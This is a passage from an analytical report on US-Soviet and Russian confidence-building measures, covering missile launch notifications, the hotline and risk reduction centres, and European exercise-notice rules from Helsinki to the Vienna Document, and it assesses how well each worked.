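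| 2014–21 | No meeting in 2014, then reviews in most years | Little sign that complaints stopped dangerous passes |
| Since 2022 | American reporting rules in force; no clear evidence of reviews | Not established |

An optimist could object that the third row is too harsh, since the passes of 2014–17 might have been worse, or ended in shooting, without known rules for pilots and captains to follow. Fahey takes roughly this view and wants the United States to invest more in the agreement. It is a reasonable guess, but the count of incidents can't show whether it is right.

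The second and third rows seem to differ because one side's aims in a close encounter had changed. The text and procedure were nearly the same in 2016 as in 1983, and relations were dreadful in both periods, so neither the rules nor hostility explains the difference. The Soviet navy of the early 1980s had a stake in professional relations with the Americans and little to gain from a collision. Russian commanders after 2014 apparently saw some use in frightening a destroyer's crew. In terms of the four race structures, their side was playing chicken, where a rule against taking risks makes it harder to win.

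## Notice of missile launches and direct lines between governments

A government that tests a missile may want to frighten someone, but it hardly ever wants a rival's radar crews to mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Advance notice makes that mistake less likely without weakening the show of strength, so even a state engaged in brinkmanship has a reason to give it. When a pilot flies low over a destroyer, however, alarming the crew may be the aim. This difference is probably a large part of why Russia and the United States both said in 2023 that they would keep giving launch notices, even though Russian aircrews had been breaking the rules for pilots since 2014.

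### Telling a test from an attack

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines soon after launch, and radars detect the missile once it rises above their horizon. Neither can show what the missile is carrying, and a test missile uses the same engines as an armed one. The warning crew must estimate where the missile will land from the first minutes of its track. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Leaders have only the time left after the crew makes its estimate to decide on a response.

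If the crew has a notice, it can check the missile's track against the announced launch site and area of ocean, and then just follow the missile. The Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko, quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), calls this responding "in tracking mode". A notice would do little to disguise an attack, because it doesn't cover a missile that comes from somewhere else or turns towards a city. A single missile aimed at a test range does no harm, and a first strike would need a great many aimed elsewhere.

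The Incidents at Sea Agreement requires warnings to pilots and mariners, but these are of limited help. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Hawaii research institute Pacific Forum, points out that the warnings give the zone and time of a hazard without disclosing that it is a missile.

### The duty of 1971

The first duty to announce missile launches came out of the strategic arms talks that began in 1969. Soviet negotiators wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action if a third country attacked, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans preferred notifications. On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. It closely follows the American proposals.

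The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each side to tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation (Article 2), and about unidentified objects detected by its warning systems or signs of interference with them (Article 3). Each side must also give advance notice of a planned missile launch, but only if the missile will fly beyond the launching state's territory and in the direction of the other party (Article 4).

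Those two conditions exclude many launches. The Soviet Union could test long-range missiles entirely within its own territory, and Russia still can. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that Russia's new Sarmat missile flew about 5,700 kilometres in a May 2026 test, from Plesetsk, in the north of European Russia, to the Kura range on the Pacific side of the country. Article 4 does not apply to a flight like that, although the launch produces the same burst of heat as any other. Article 4 also sets no minimum warning period and does not list what the notice must contain. Britain and France signed similar agreements with Moscow later in the 1970s, but those agreements left out launch notices.

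The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have widened the duty to give notice, though only slightly, according to Alberque and colleagues. President Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the wider duty never took effect.

### The agreement of 1988

By the spring of 1988 the two sides had written launch notices into the draft of another arms treaty, START, which was still three years from completion. In mid-May the United States proposed moving them into a separate agreement. The Soviet side accepted on 29 May and handed over a draft "very similar to ours", according to the White House's *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater*, published under Reagan's name. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow on 31 May. Because it was separate, the notices have not depended on an arms treaty since, and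 they have continued after two such treaties ended.

The agreement, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988), has six short articles and requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of either type of missile, whatever direction it flies in. The notice must include the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile's re-entry vehicles should come down. It stays valid for four days from the planned date, so a launch delayed one day by bad weather needs no second notice. A cancelled launch needs no further notice either.

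The drafters varied how precise a notice must be according to what each side had to hide. For a launch from land, the notice names the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, whose safety depends on keeping its location secret, the notice need only name a sea, a bay or one quarter of an ocean. The notice gives coordinates for the impact area, but the notifying side decides how large to draw it. That side does not have to disclose the missile type, the number of warheads or the purpose of the test.

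The agreement has no inspectors and little need for them, because each side's warning systems are built to detect the launches it covers. A party that failed to give notice would usually be found out within minutes. The agreement has unlimited duration, and a party must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, twice as long as under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, shorter-range ballistic missiles or ordinary space rockets, and it binds only two countries. The START treaty of 1991 extended notification to launches in which an ICBM carried something into the upper atmosphere or space, and required the notifying country to name the type of missile. Those additions lapsed with the treaty in December 2009.

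### Two attempts at something larger

In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share what their early-warning systems detected, and in June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have staffed it around the clock, with another 62 Russians in support. Its coverage was to start with ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles and expand, over three phases, to every ballistic missile with a range or peak altitude above 500 kilometres. In December 2000 a second memorandum added notices before and after launches, including launches of space rockets.

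The idea had an advantage over notices alone because it would help with false detections as well as misread tests. If a Russian officer saw something odd on the screen, an American colleague at the next desk could say whether American satellites had detected it too.

The centre never opened. The talks stalled in 2001, when the new Bush administration gave priority to missile defence, and later broke down over funding, liability and taxes. Russia then refused to implement the December memorandum while the United States went ahead with missile defences in Europe. The Obama administration tried again without much success, and the two sides gave up after Russia violated a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

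The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 widened launch notices to many more countries but made them weaker. About 150 states have subscribed. They undertake to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, with the general class of the vehicle, the planned window, the launch area and the direction, and to exchange yearly declarations about their programmes. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel are among those outside it. (India and Pakistan have launch notices of their own.)

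Compliance has been uneven. The United States made its notices conditional on progress on the joint centre and at first sent none. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States then started in 2010 in the hope of bringing Russia back. The American centre that handles these messages sent 46 notices under the code in 2017 and 114 in 2022. The increase probably came more from commercial space launches than from missile tests. Alberque and colleagues consider it impossible to judge from open sources how well either country complies.

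They conclude from this history that modest, clearly defined agreements last and broad, intrusive ones fail. That seems accurate as a description but is less encouraging as a lesson, because the joint centre failed over missile defence, the subject on which the two sides most distrusted each other's intentions. The 1988 agreement never had to cover missile defence.

### The hotline

Governments need a channel for launch notices and for unplanned messages. The first direct line between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments had discussed the idea in larger disarmament talks in 1961 and 1962, moved it into bilateral talks because the larger talks were making no progress, and signed a memorandum in June 1963. The line carried text rather than speech, which gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. The parties updated it in 1971, 1984 and 1988,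 adding satellite links and then facsimile, which let them send maps and diagrams.

The Washington-Moscow hotline was first put to serious use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message on the first morning, and he and President Johnson exchanged messages throughout the fighting. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the carrier aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. The message worked much like a launch notice, since Soviet commanders would have seen American warplanes flying towards a war zone and could have guessed wrongly at the reason. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten Soviet action, including military action, if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

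The direct line played a smaller part in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria were again at war with Israel. Washington and Moscow exchanged messages on it, but the most dangerous message of the crisis came through the Soviet ambassador. In it, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt on its own. The Americans responded by raising the alert level of their forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the middle step of a five-step scale. They offered no reassurance because they wanted Soviet leaders to notice the alert and worry.

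A line between leaders can therefore carry a threat as easily as an explanation, and leaders can ignore it when they want the other side to stay uncertain. The text link was still useful in 1967, when it removed at least one likely misunderstanding, but it did not settle the dispute over Syria or give either side a reason to reduce its aims.

### The centres, and why routine traffic matters

In 1983 a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner (who had negotiated the naval agreement) proposed a second kind of channel, centres in both capitals where specialists would watch for nuclear incidents, handle nuclear terrorism and discuss doctrine. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) agreed on 15 September 1987 do much less. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) recounts that Soviet negotiators insisted on a strictly nuclear function, and the centres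 became offices for sending and receiving the notifications that other agreements require. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty, which relied heavily on the centres, so she is not a neutral judge of them.

This work was dull, which turned out to be useful. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year and had sent or received about 15,000 by its tenth anniversary. Over time it also began to carry messages under other agreements, including notices about cyber incidents from 2013. Staff are on duty day and night to translate incoming messages and send them to the right agencies, and they test the line every two hours with a person at each end.

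A direct line reserved for emergencies can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed. The cable may be dead, the interpreter may have retired, or the officer who answers may not know whom to wake. Using the line for routine notices of missile tests exposes these faults when they are easy to fix. Regular use also settles who may send a notice. Governments agree on the formats beforehand, so a duty officer can send one without asking a minister, and the recipient knows that it is genuine.

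The best public example of an unplanned message is from 11 September 2001. After the attacks on New York and Washington, the United States again went to DEFCON 3. The military link from the Pentagon to Moscow was down, so Richard Armitage, the Deputy Secretary of State, sent word through the NRRC that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Washington had used the same alert level in 1973 to put pressure on Moscow, but this time it wanted Moscow to understand its intentions. It is harder to judge how much danger the message averted, because the reason for the alert was on television worldwide and President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush with an offer of help.

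### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket. They had told the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance, by the established procedure. Russian early-warning crews detected the rocket, did not know what it was and reported it as a possible missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Yeltsin. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, he put the strategic forces on high alert and spent several minutes considering with his top commanders whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases", which are used to order a launch.

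A launch notice has to pass through several hands before it does any good:

1. The launching side writes it and sends it in time.
2. An office on the other side receives it and understands what it is.
3. That office passes it to the armed forces.
4. The armed forces pass it to the warning centres.
5. The crew on duty has it to hand when the track appears.

Norway sent the notice correctly, and it reached the Russian Foreign Ministry. For reasons still unknown, it never reached the Ministry of Defence, so the radar crew was in the same position as if Norway had sent nothing. If success were measured by the number of notices sent, this launch would have counted as one.

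Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have reached the right people had it gone through the Russian NRRC. They have a good argument, since the centre belongs to the Ministry of Defence, its staff handle launch notices as their job, and this route would have skipped the step that failed. But the centre would still have had to get the message to the radar crews, and the Russian armed forces were in poor shape in 1995. The 1988 agreement did not cover the launch, because Norway was not a party and a research rocket is not a strategic missile.

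People often cite the incident as one of the closest calls of the nuclear age. Whether or not it was that close, it shows that unfamiliar launches are the dangerous ones. American and Russian crews had seen hundreds of tests from each other's usual ranges, with and without notice. The rocket that caused trouble was unfamiliar and came from a direction from which a Russian officer might well expect a surprise attack.

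### Notices during the tension of 1979–85

The 1971 agreement required notices of some launches, but there is little public evidence of how faithfully the two sides sent them between the invasion of Afghanistan and Gorbachev's arrival. Attempts to extend the requirement during those years failed. In November 1982 President Reagan proposed notice of all test launches of ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and land-based intermediate-range missiles, regardless of direction. The Soviet government refused to treat such measures separately from a finished arms treaty, and after December 1983 it refused to set a date for more talks on that treaty.

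The Soviet side refused a measure that it readily accepted in a very similar form five years later. Neither country's missiles had become easier to tell apart in the meantime, so the reason for the change must have been political. A government can withhold a new reassurance as a bargaining chip even when it would itself benefit.

The hotline fared better. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add facsimile transmission to it in 1984, while relations were still very poor. Neither had to make a public concession to improve equipment they already shared.

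Launch notices could not have helped in the most frightening known incident of those years, because no missile had been launched. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five missiles on their way from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alarm. If the United States had been announcing every test by then, the absence of a notice would have ruled out a test as an innocent explanation. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement might have applied, since it concerns unidentified objects on warning systems, but the incident became public only in the 1990s, which suggests that Moscow kept it secret. Any government would find it hard to tell its main enemy that its warning satellites do not work, especially when relations were as tense as they were that month.

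### From the invasion of Ukraine to the end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and was the last treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear forces. It also required frequent notifications. Published totals vary, mainly because they come from different dates. An early State Department *New START Treaty Implementation Update* gave more than 2,300, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov give more than 25,000. The official count on 1 February 2023, four weeks before Russia stopped sending notifications, was 25,449. The American centre's yearly figures are consistent with this count. Those for 2017 to 2022, which cover half of the treaty's first twelve years, add up to 12,892, about half the total.

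Hardly any of these notifications concerned launches. Most reported changes in the status or location of missiles and launchers. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026). The two countries exchanged 2,073 notifications under the treaty in 2022, while the United States tests only a few ICBMs a year. The total shows that the line was used often, but not how often either country announced a missile test. The centre's published figures for those years have no separate entry for the 1988 agreement.

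That traffic continued at its usual level through the first year of the war in Ukraine. But when Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special duty regime" at the start of the invasion, the United States postponed an ICBM test that it could have announced in the normal way. American officials evidently thought that, for at least a few weeks, a test launch would be risky even with advance notice.

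In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, and on 28 February Russia stopped providing the data and notifications the treaty required, as the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) records. The United States kept providing its own until 1 June, hoping to bring Russia back, and then withheld them too. Both sides made an exception for launches. In the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States announced that it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. Two days later the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia would do the same to avoid dangerous escalation, according to TASS's *Russia, US to retain notifications on ICBM, SLBM launches under 1988 treaty* (2023).

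The two governments were treating almost everything in their relationship except launch notices as a source of leverage. A report that a missile has moved from one base to another mainly helps the rival, who can use it to check compliance with the treaty, so withholding it hurts the rival and does the sender little harm. A launch notice protects the sender at least as much as the recipient, who might otherwise mistake a test for an attack and fire back, so withholding it would be a poor way to apply pressure. Russia did suspend an air safety agreement with the United States in Syria in June 2017, though it resumed cooperation soon afterwards. The risk there was a collision between two aircraft rather than a nuclear exchange.

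Russia has even given notice of an attack, warning the United States in November 2024 before it fired an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. If the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, as the Pentagon described it, the 1988 agreement did not require the warning. The notice kept American crews from mistaking the missile's target, and it did not conflict with Moscow's aim of intimidating Ukraine and its supporters.

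New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year if Washington did too, but the United States never formally replied. On the day it expired, Korotchenko urged both countries to keep up launch notices, which he described as a product of the treaty. The duty to give notice actually rests on the 1988 agreement, which the State Department had confirmed in April 2025 "remain[s] in force independent of New START". Also on 5 February, American and Russian officials agreed to restore regular contact between senior commanders, which had lapsed in 2021.

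It is harder to establish whether the notices have continued since then. Alberque and colleagues, writing in May 2026, infer that they have, because neither side has accused the other of missing one. The inference is reasonable because Washington publicly condemned Russia's failure to send New START notifications for two years running, and would probably also have objected to an unannounced ICBM launch. But the messages are confidential, and an administration that wanted a new treaty might have had reasons to overlook a lapse.

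Both countries have continued to test missiles. Russia launched the Sarmat on 12 May 2026. The United States launched an unarmed Minuteman III from California on the night of 17 November, shortly before President Trump was due to meet the Russian and Chinese leaders. The US Air Force said it had scheduled the test years earlier and the launch was "not in response to world events" (Cook 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*). Under the 1988 agreement, each country should have given notice of its launch. After one Minuteman III test, Ryabkov was asked whether Washington had given notice and replied that the agreement "is working", according to B92's *Moscow admits*. It is unclear whether that was before or after the treaty expired.

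A dispute in August 2026 also left it unclear whether the United States and Russia were still exchanging launch notices. The United States and 40 other states called on all countries to give at least a day's notice of launches of ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and space rockets, and the Russian Foreign Ministry dismissed the appeal as baseless (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). The ministry also said that it did not count Moscow among the appeal's addressees (Церковный, *МИД России назвал несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках баллистических ракет*, 2026). This could mean that Russia already gives the United States such notice, or only that it will not take instructions. The exchange was probably still going on in late 2026, but no published record proves it.

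### How the notices and lines score

| Measure | Legal survival | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Yes | Used in the crises of 1967 and 1973 | Probably removed a misunderstanding in 1967; also carried a threat |
| Accidents Measures Agreement (1971) | Yes | Little public evidence | Not established |
| NRRCs (1987) | Yes | Constant traffic, with tests every two hours as of 2023 | Plausible; the clearest case is September 2001 |
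| Launch notices (1988) | Yes, beyond two arms treaties | Both sides committed to them in 2023; probably still exchanged in late 2026 | Plausible, but probably small for tests from familiar ranges |
| Joint Data Exchange Center (2000) | Signed, never put into effect | None | None |
| Hague Code (2002) | Yes, as a voluntary code | Uneven | Not established |

The 1988 agreement has a better record of staying in force and being carried out than the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but its effect is more doubtful. No well-known case exists of an American or Russian crew mistaking an announced test for an attack, but the two sides also tested missiles for decades before 1988, mostly without any duty to announce them, and no war resulted. Crews learn what a launch from Vandenberg or Plesetsk looks like, so the notice adds the most when a launch is unusual or when relations are so bad that a familiar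 one looks suspicious. Nobody can count the alarms it prevented in those cases.

The agreement leaves out the launches that may worry warning crews most, such as a foreign research rocket, a new kind of cruise missile or a false launch reported by a faulty computer. Extending notice to the first two would require more parties and wider definitions, which is roughly what the Hague Code and the joint centre attempted. Dealing with the third would require the rivals to compare what their warning systems were detecting while the alarm was still going on, which they agreed to do in 2000 but never did.

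## Notice and observation of military exercises in Europe

A large army exercise can look almost exactly like the start of an invasion, because in both cases divisions leave their barracks, headquarters set up field radio links and trains bring fuel forward. A neighbour may see no difference until the last day, when the troops either go home or cross a border. The CIA's *Intelligence Information Report* (1983), which relied on a secret source, describes exercises in which the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, rehearsed moving troops across Poland and planned the hospital bases and blood banks that a war would require. In 1968 Moscow used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia (Miles, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, 2020).

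If every government announces its large exercises weeks ahead, an unannounced concentration of troops stands out. A government planning an attack could announce the build-up as an exercise, but that would give the intended victim weeks to prepare and might bring foreign officers to observe it. If it made no announcement, other governments could take the build-up as a warning of attack.

Western governments pressed for such rules in the 1970s out of concern about the Soviet Union. NATO named two main sources of instability in Europe: the Soviet tendency to put military pressure on other European states, and the ambiguity of Soviet military activities. Notice of exercises directly addresses the ambiguity but does much less about the pressure, because a government that wants to intimidate a neighbour may be glad for everyone to know about its exercise.

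### The rules of 1975 and 1986

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania, adopted the first rules on notice and observation of military exercises in the Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975. The Soviet government accepted them grudgingly but at first treated them quite positively, according to a declassified document published by Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog. The Soviet news agency TASS gave them nearly a full page of its four-and-a-half-page account of the Final Act.

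Eleven years later, the same 35 states agreed on a much stricter set of measures. The table compares the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) with its *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Political commitment on a "voluntary basis" | Politically binding |
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for a landing by sea or parachute |
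| Length of notice | 21 days, or as early as possible if arranged later | 42 days |
| Exercises that surprise the troops themselves | No special rule | Notice when the exercise begins |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European frontiers | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | The host invites whom it chooses | The host must invite every member state, from 17,000 troops (5,000 for landings) |
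| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal; at most three a year in any one country |
| Forecasts | None | A yearly calendar, which must include any exercise above 40,000 troops; two years' warning above 75,000 |

Inspection was the largest change. A state that doubted its neighbour's compliance could request an inspection by naming an area and giving its reasons. The neighbour could dispute the reasons but could not delay the visit by doing so. It had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors could spend 48 hours inspecting the area from the ground or the air, but they had no right to enter sensitive military sites.

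The Stockholm text also left two gaps. It counted troops together only if they took part in the same exercise under a single operational command, so a state could run two exercises of 12,000 troops side by side, under separate commands, without announcing either. The text also let states test readiness by holding exercises without warning their troops or notifying foreign governments beforehand. States had to invite observers to these surprise exercises only if they lasted more than 72 hours.

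The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on each state's forces, visits to check the data, and a procedure for asking about unusual military activity. A state has 48 hours to answer such a question, and the state that asked can then call a meeting. The 1992 version lowered the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and the threshold for observers to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The latest version dates from 2011.

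### Poland and Zapad-81

The first serious test of the Helsinki rules came in Poland, where strikes in August 1980 led to Solidarity, an independent trade union that Moscow regarded as a threat. According to a CIA source, whose report the agency marked as not finally evaluated, the Soviet General Staff planned to use an exercise called Soyuz-80, due to begin on 9 December, as cover for sending 15 divisions into Poland. That force would have far exceeded the 25,000-troop threshold for notice, so Moscow had to give notice by 18 November unless it could claim it had decided late. It gave none, and NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981) records that the Eastern governments announced no manoeuvres between October 1980 and May 1981. The Soviet side cancelled the operation on 6 or 7 December, but the CIA report does not connect the cancellation with the Helsinki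 rules.

The same source said that Moscow intended the next exercise, Soyuz-81, to put pressure on Poland and NATO. During the exercise, in March and April 1981, Soviet signals units entered Poland without asking permission, and the exercise ran a week longer than planned. Yet the British government told Parliament that it had no evidence that more than 25,000 troops took part (Hansard, 1981). NATO also found no breach of the rule on notice, although it considered the Soviet manoeuvres around Poland an implicit violation of the Final Act's ban on threats of force. The Soviet Union could therefore use an exercise to threaten a neighbour for weeks without having to give notice.

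On 14 August 1981, exactly 21 days before Zapad-81 began, the Soviet government announced manoeuvres in the Baltic Sea and in the military districts next to Poland. Solidarity's first national congress opened the day after the exercise started. The notice met the deadline but left out the number of troops and the types of units, which the Final Act required. Western diplomats asked in Moscow for the missing details but did not receive them, according to NATO's report (November 1981). The Soviet Union invited no observers, and its own press reports suggested that about 100,000 troops took part, as Hansard (1982) records. Moscow was evidently willing to publicise the number but not to put it in a formal notice. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inadequate notice had violated a political commitment (Reagan Library, 1984).

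The Soviet Union continued to comply in these years, though selectively. The Warsaw Pact announced about 60,000 troops for its exercise Shield '82 in Bulgaria, but its original notice omitted the participating countries and the types of forces (Hansard, 1983). In January 1984 the British government reported that Moscow had given the full 21 days' notice of two more exercises, with 26,000 and 23,000 men, and had invited observers to the smaller one (Hansard, 1984). Moscow had not been obliged to announce the smaller exercise, which was below the notification threshold.

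Observers did not necessarily learn much. The CIA's source described the Shield exercises as showpieces, with demonstrations that the troops had rehearsed for months. The rules also had no bearing on how the Polish crisis ended, because the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981 with its own forces.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the change from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the script, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons. NATO answered with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and then, when these failed to stop the advance, with an all-out attack.

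Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which staffs send messages without moving their divisions. The Helsinki rules almost certainly did not require notice of it, because they applied to manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm rules would not have required notice either, since they cover activities "in the field". Both sets of rules focused on soldiers and tanks, but the greatest fear in Moscow that year was of a nuclear attack, which would need very few of either.

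Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that telegrams from Moscow that week showed fear that the exercise was cover for a nuclear first strike. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw Warsaw Pact forces raise their alert and advised against responding in kind. In 1990 a presidential intelligence advisory board concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared* treats the board's report as proof that the scare was real.

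Miles, using archives from the former Warsaw Pact, argues that Soviet leaders never considered striking first. East German officers knew the script for Able Archer in detail beforehand, and Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise barely more than a page. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner in September, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Some missile units raised their alert level, but their officers were told this was for the national holiday on 7 November.

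Miles has the better evidence about the leadership, since the case that war was close depends heavily on Gordievsky, who reported telegrams rather than decisions. But the KGB's archives remain largely closed, and many of the Soviet officials who deny there was a scare spoke long afterwards. The advisory board also wrote that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". If some officers were really worried but the leadership had no plan to strike first, that would fit most of the evidence both sides cite.

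If Miles is right, the Soviet side had sources of reassurance that did not depend on the Helsinki rules. Its officers had watched similar exercises every year, East Germany had a spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, and Soviet listeners monitored the circuits that would have carried an order to use nuclear weapons. Washington also kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

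### Why stricter rules had to wait until 1986

Governments agreed on the outline of stricter rules while relations were still very bad. In 1981 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered to extend the zone of notice to the Urals if the West extended its own in return. At a CSCE meeting in Madrid, which ended in the same month the airliner was shot down, governments agreed that the next measures would be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to all of Europe.

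Turning this into rules took three more years. Talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984, and NATO proposed a package within a week. The Soviet side preferred general declarations, and the two sides argued about the purpose of the conference for eighteen months. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* credits the meeting of Reagan and Gorbachev in Geneva with giving the talks political impetus. An agreement became possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspections on its territory. In the last days of the talks, NATO accepted higher thresholds than it had wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Accord at Stockholm* noted that this was the first arms control agreement since the SALT II treaty of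 1979.

Inspection required the Soviet Union to give up more secrecy than NATO, whose exercises were already fairly open. A government that treats secrecy as a military asset will probably give it up only when it expects to gain less from confrontation, as Gorbachev did. American officers made the first inspection on Soviet soil, near Minsk, in August 1987. The strictest rules therefore took effect as the danger of war in Europe was receding, so their smooth operation in those years is little evidence of how they would have worked in 1981.

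### Snap exercises and two invasions

The Vienna Document kept both gaps in the Stockholm text, and Russia later used them. For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have obliged them to invite observers. Western governments counted concurrent exercises as part of the same operation and put the total several times higher.

Russia also revived snap inspections, large exercises that commanders order without warning their troops. On 26 February 2014 President Putin ordered one that involved about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. Because the exercise was officially a surprise to the troops, Russia could say that it did not have to notify other states in advance. Ukraine invited foreign military observers under the Vienna Document, but armed men turned them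 back at the edge of Crimea.

In February 2022, with Russian forces massed around Ukraine, Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise in Belarus that they said was too small to require notice. Ukraine used the Vienna procedure to ask Russia to explain its troop movements. Russia did not answer within 48 hours and did not attend the meeting that followed. On 20 February, when the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay, and four days later they advanced on Kyiv.

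The procedure did expose Russia's behaviour, since a government with an innocent explanation could easily have given it. But American officials had been warning of an invasion for months, based on satellite images and other intelligence, so Russia's silence mostly confirmed what they had said. Exposure also mattered little to a government that had already accepted the consequences of war. Notice can deprive an attacker of surprise and give the victim time to prepare, but it cannot stop a state that has decided to attack and thinks it can win without surprise.

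No state has formally renounced the Vienna Document, but its members have not agreed on an update since 2011, and by 2023 Russia had stopped supplying its yearly data. Some practices continue. Foreign officers, including Americans, watched Zapad-2025 at Belarus's invitation. It is unclear how much of the rest still works in late 2026.

### How the exercise rules score

None of these documents is a treaty, so legal survival here means only that the parties still treat the commitment as standing.

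| Rules and period | Legal survival | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1979–83 | Yes | Selective; key details missing for Zapad-81 | Little sign of any; did not prevent pressure on Poland |
| Stockholm and early Vienna, 1987–91 | Yes, with Vienna replacing Stockholm | Notices, observers and inspections | Plausible, but relations were improving anyway |
| Vienna, 2014–21 | Yes | Continued, with evasion through snap and split exercises | Did not prevent the seizure of Crimea |
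| Vienna, since 2022 | Nominal | Russia ignored questions and stopped sending data | Confirmed a warning; did not prevent the invasion |

Exercise notices have a weaker record than launch notices, probably because they mostly protect the sender's neighbours, whereas a launch notice also protects the sender. A government that hopes to frighten or invade a neighbour therefore has little reason to give full notice of an exercise.

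## Open skies overflights

In July 1955, at a conference in Geneva with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the two superpowers let each other's planes photograph their territory, so that neither could secretly prepare a surprise attack. Moscow refused, although it admitted foreign inspectors to its military exercises three decades later. No open skies treaty operated during the Cold War. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, and governments signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. It came into force only on 1 January 2002, so it was tested under tension during the wars in Georgia and Ukraine rather than the crises of the early 1980s.

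### Why the more secretive side refuses an equal exchange

The Soviet government regarded overflights as espionage and thought the United States would gain more from them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). It was probably right about the second point. Neither side had satellites in 1955, but a Soviet attaché in Washington could buy good maps and read about new air bases in the newspapers, while an American attaché in Moscow could do little of either. Suppose each country had 100 air bases, and Moscow knew where 80 of the American ones were while Washington knew of only 20 Soviet ones. If an equal exchange of flights revealed every base, the United States would find 80 more Soviet bases, and the Soviet Union would find 20 more American ones.

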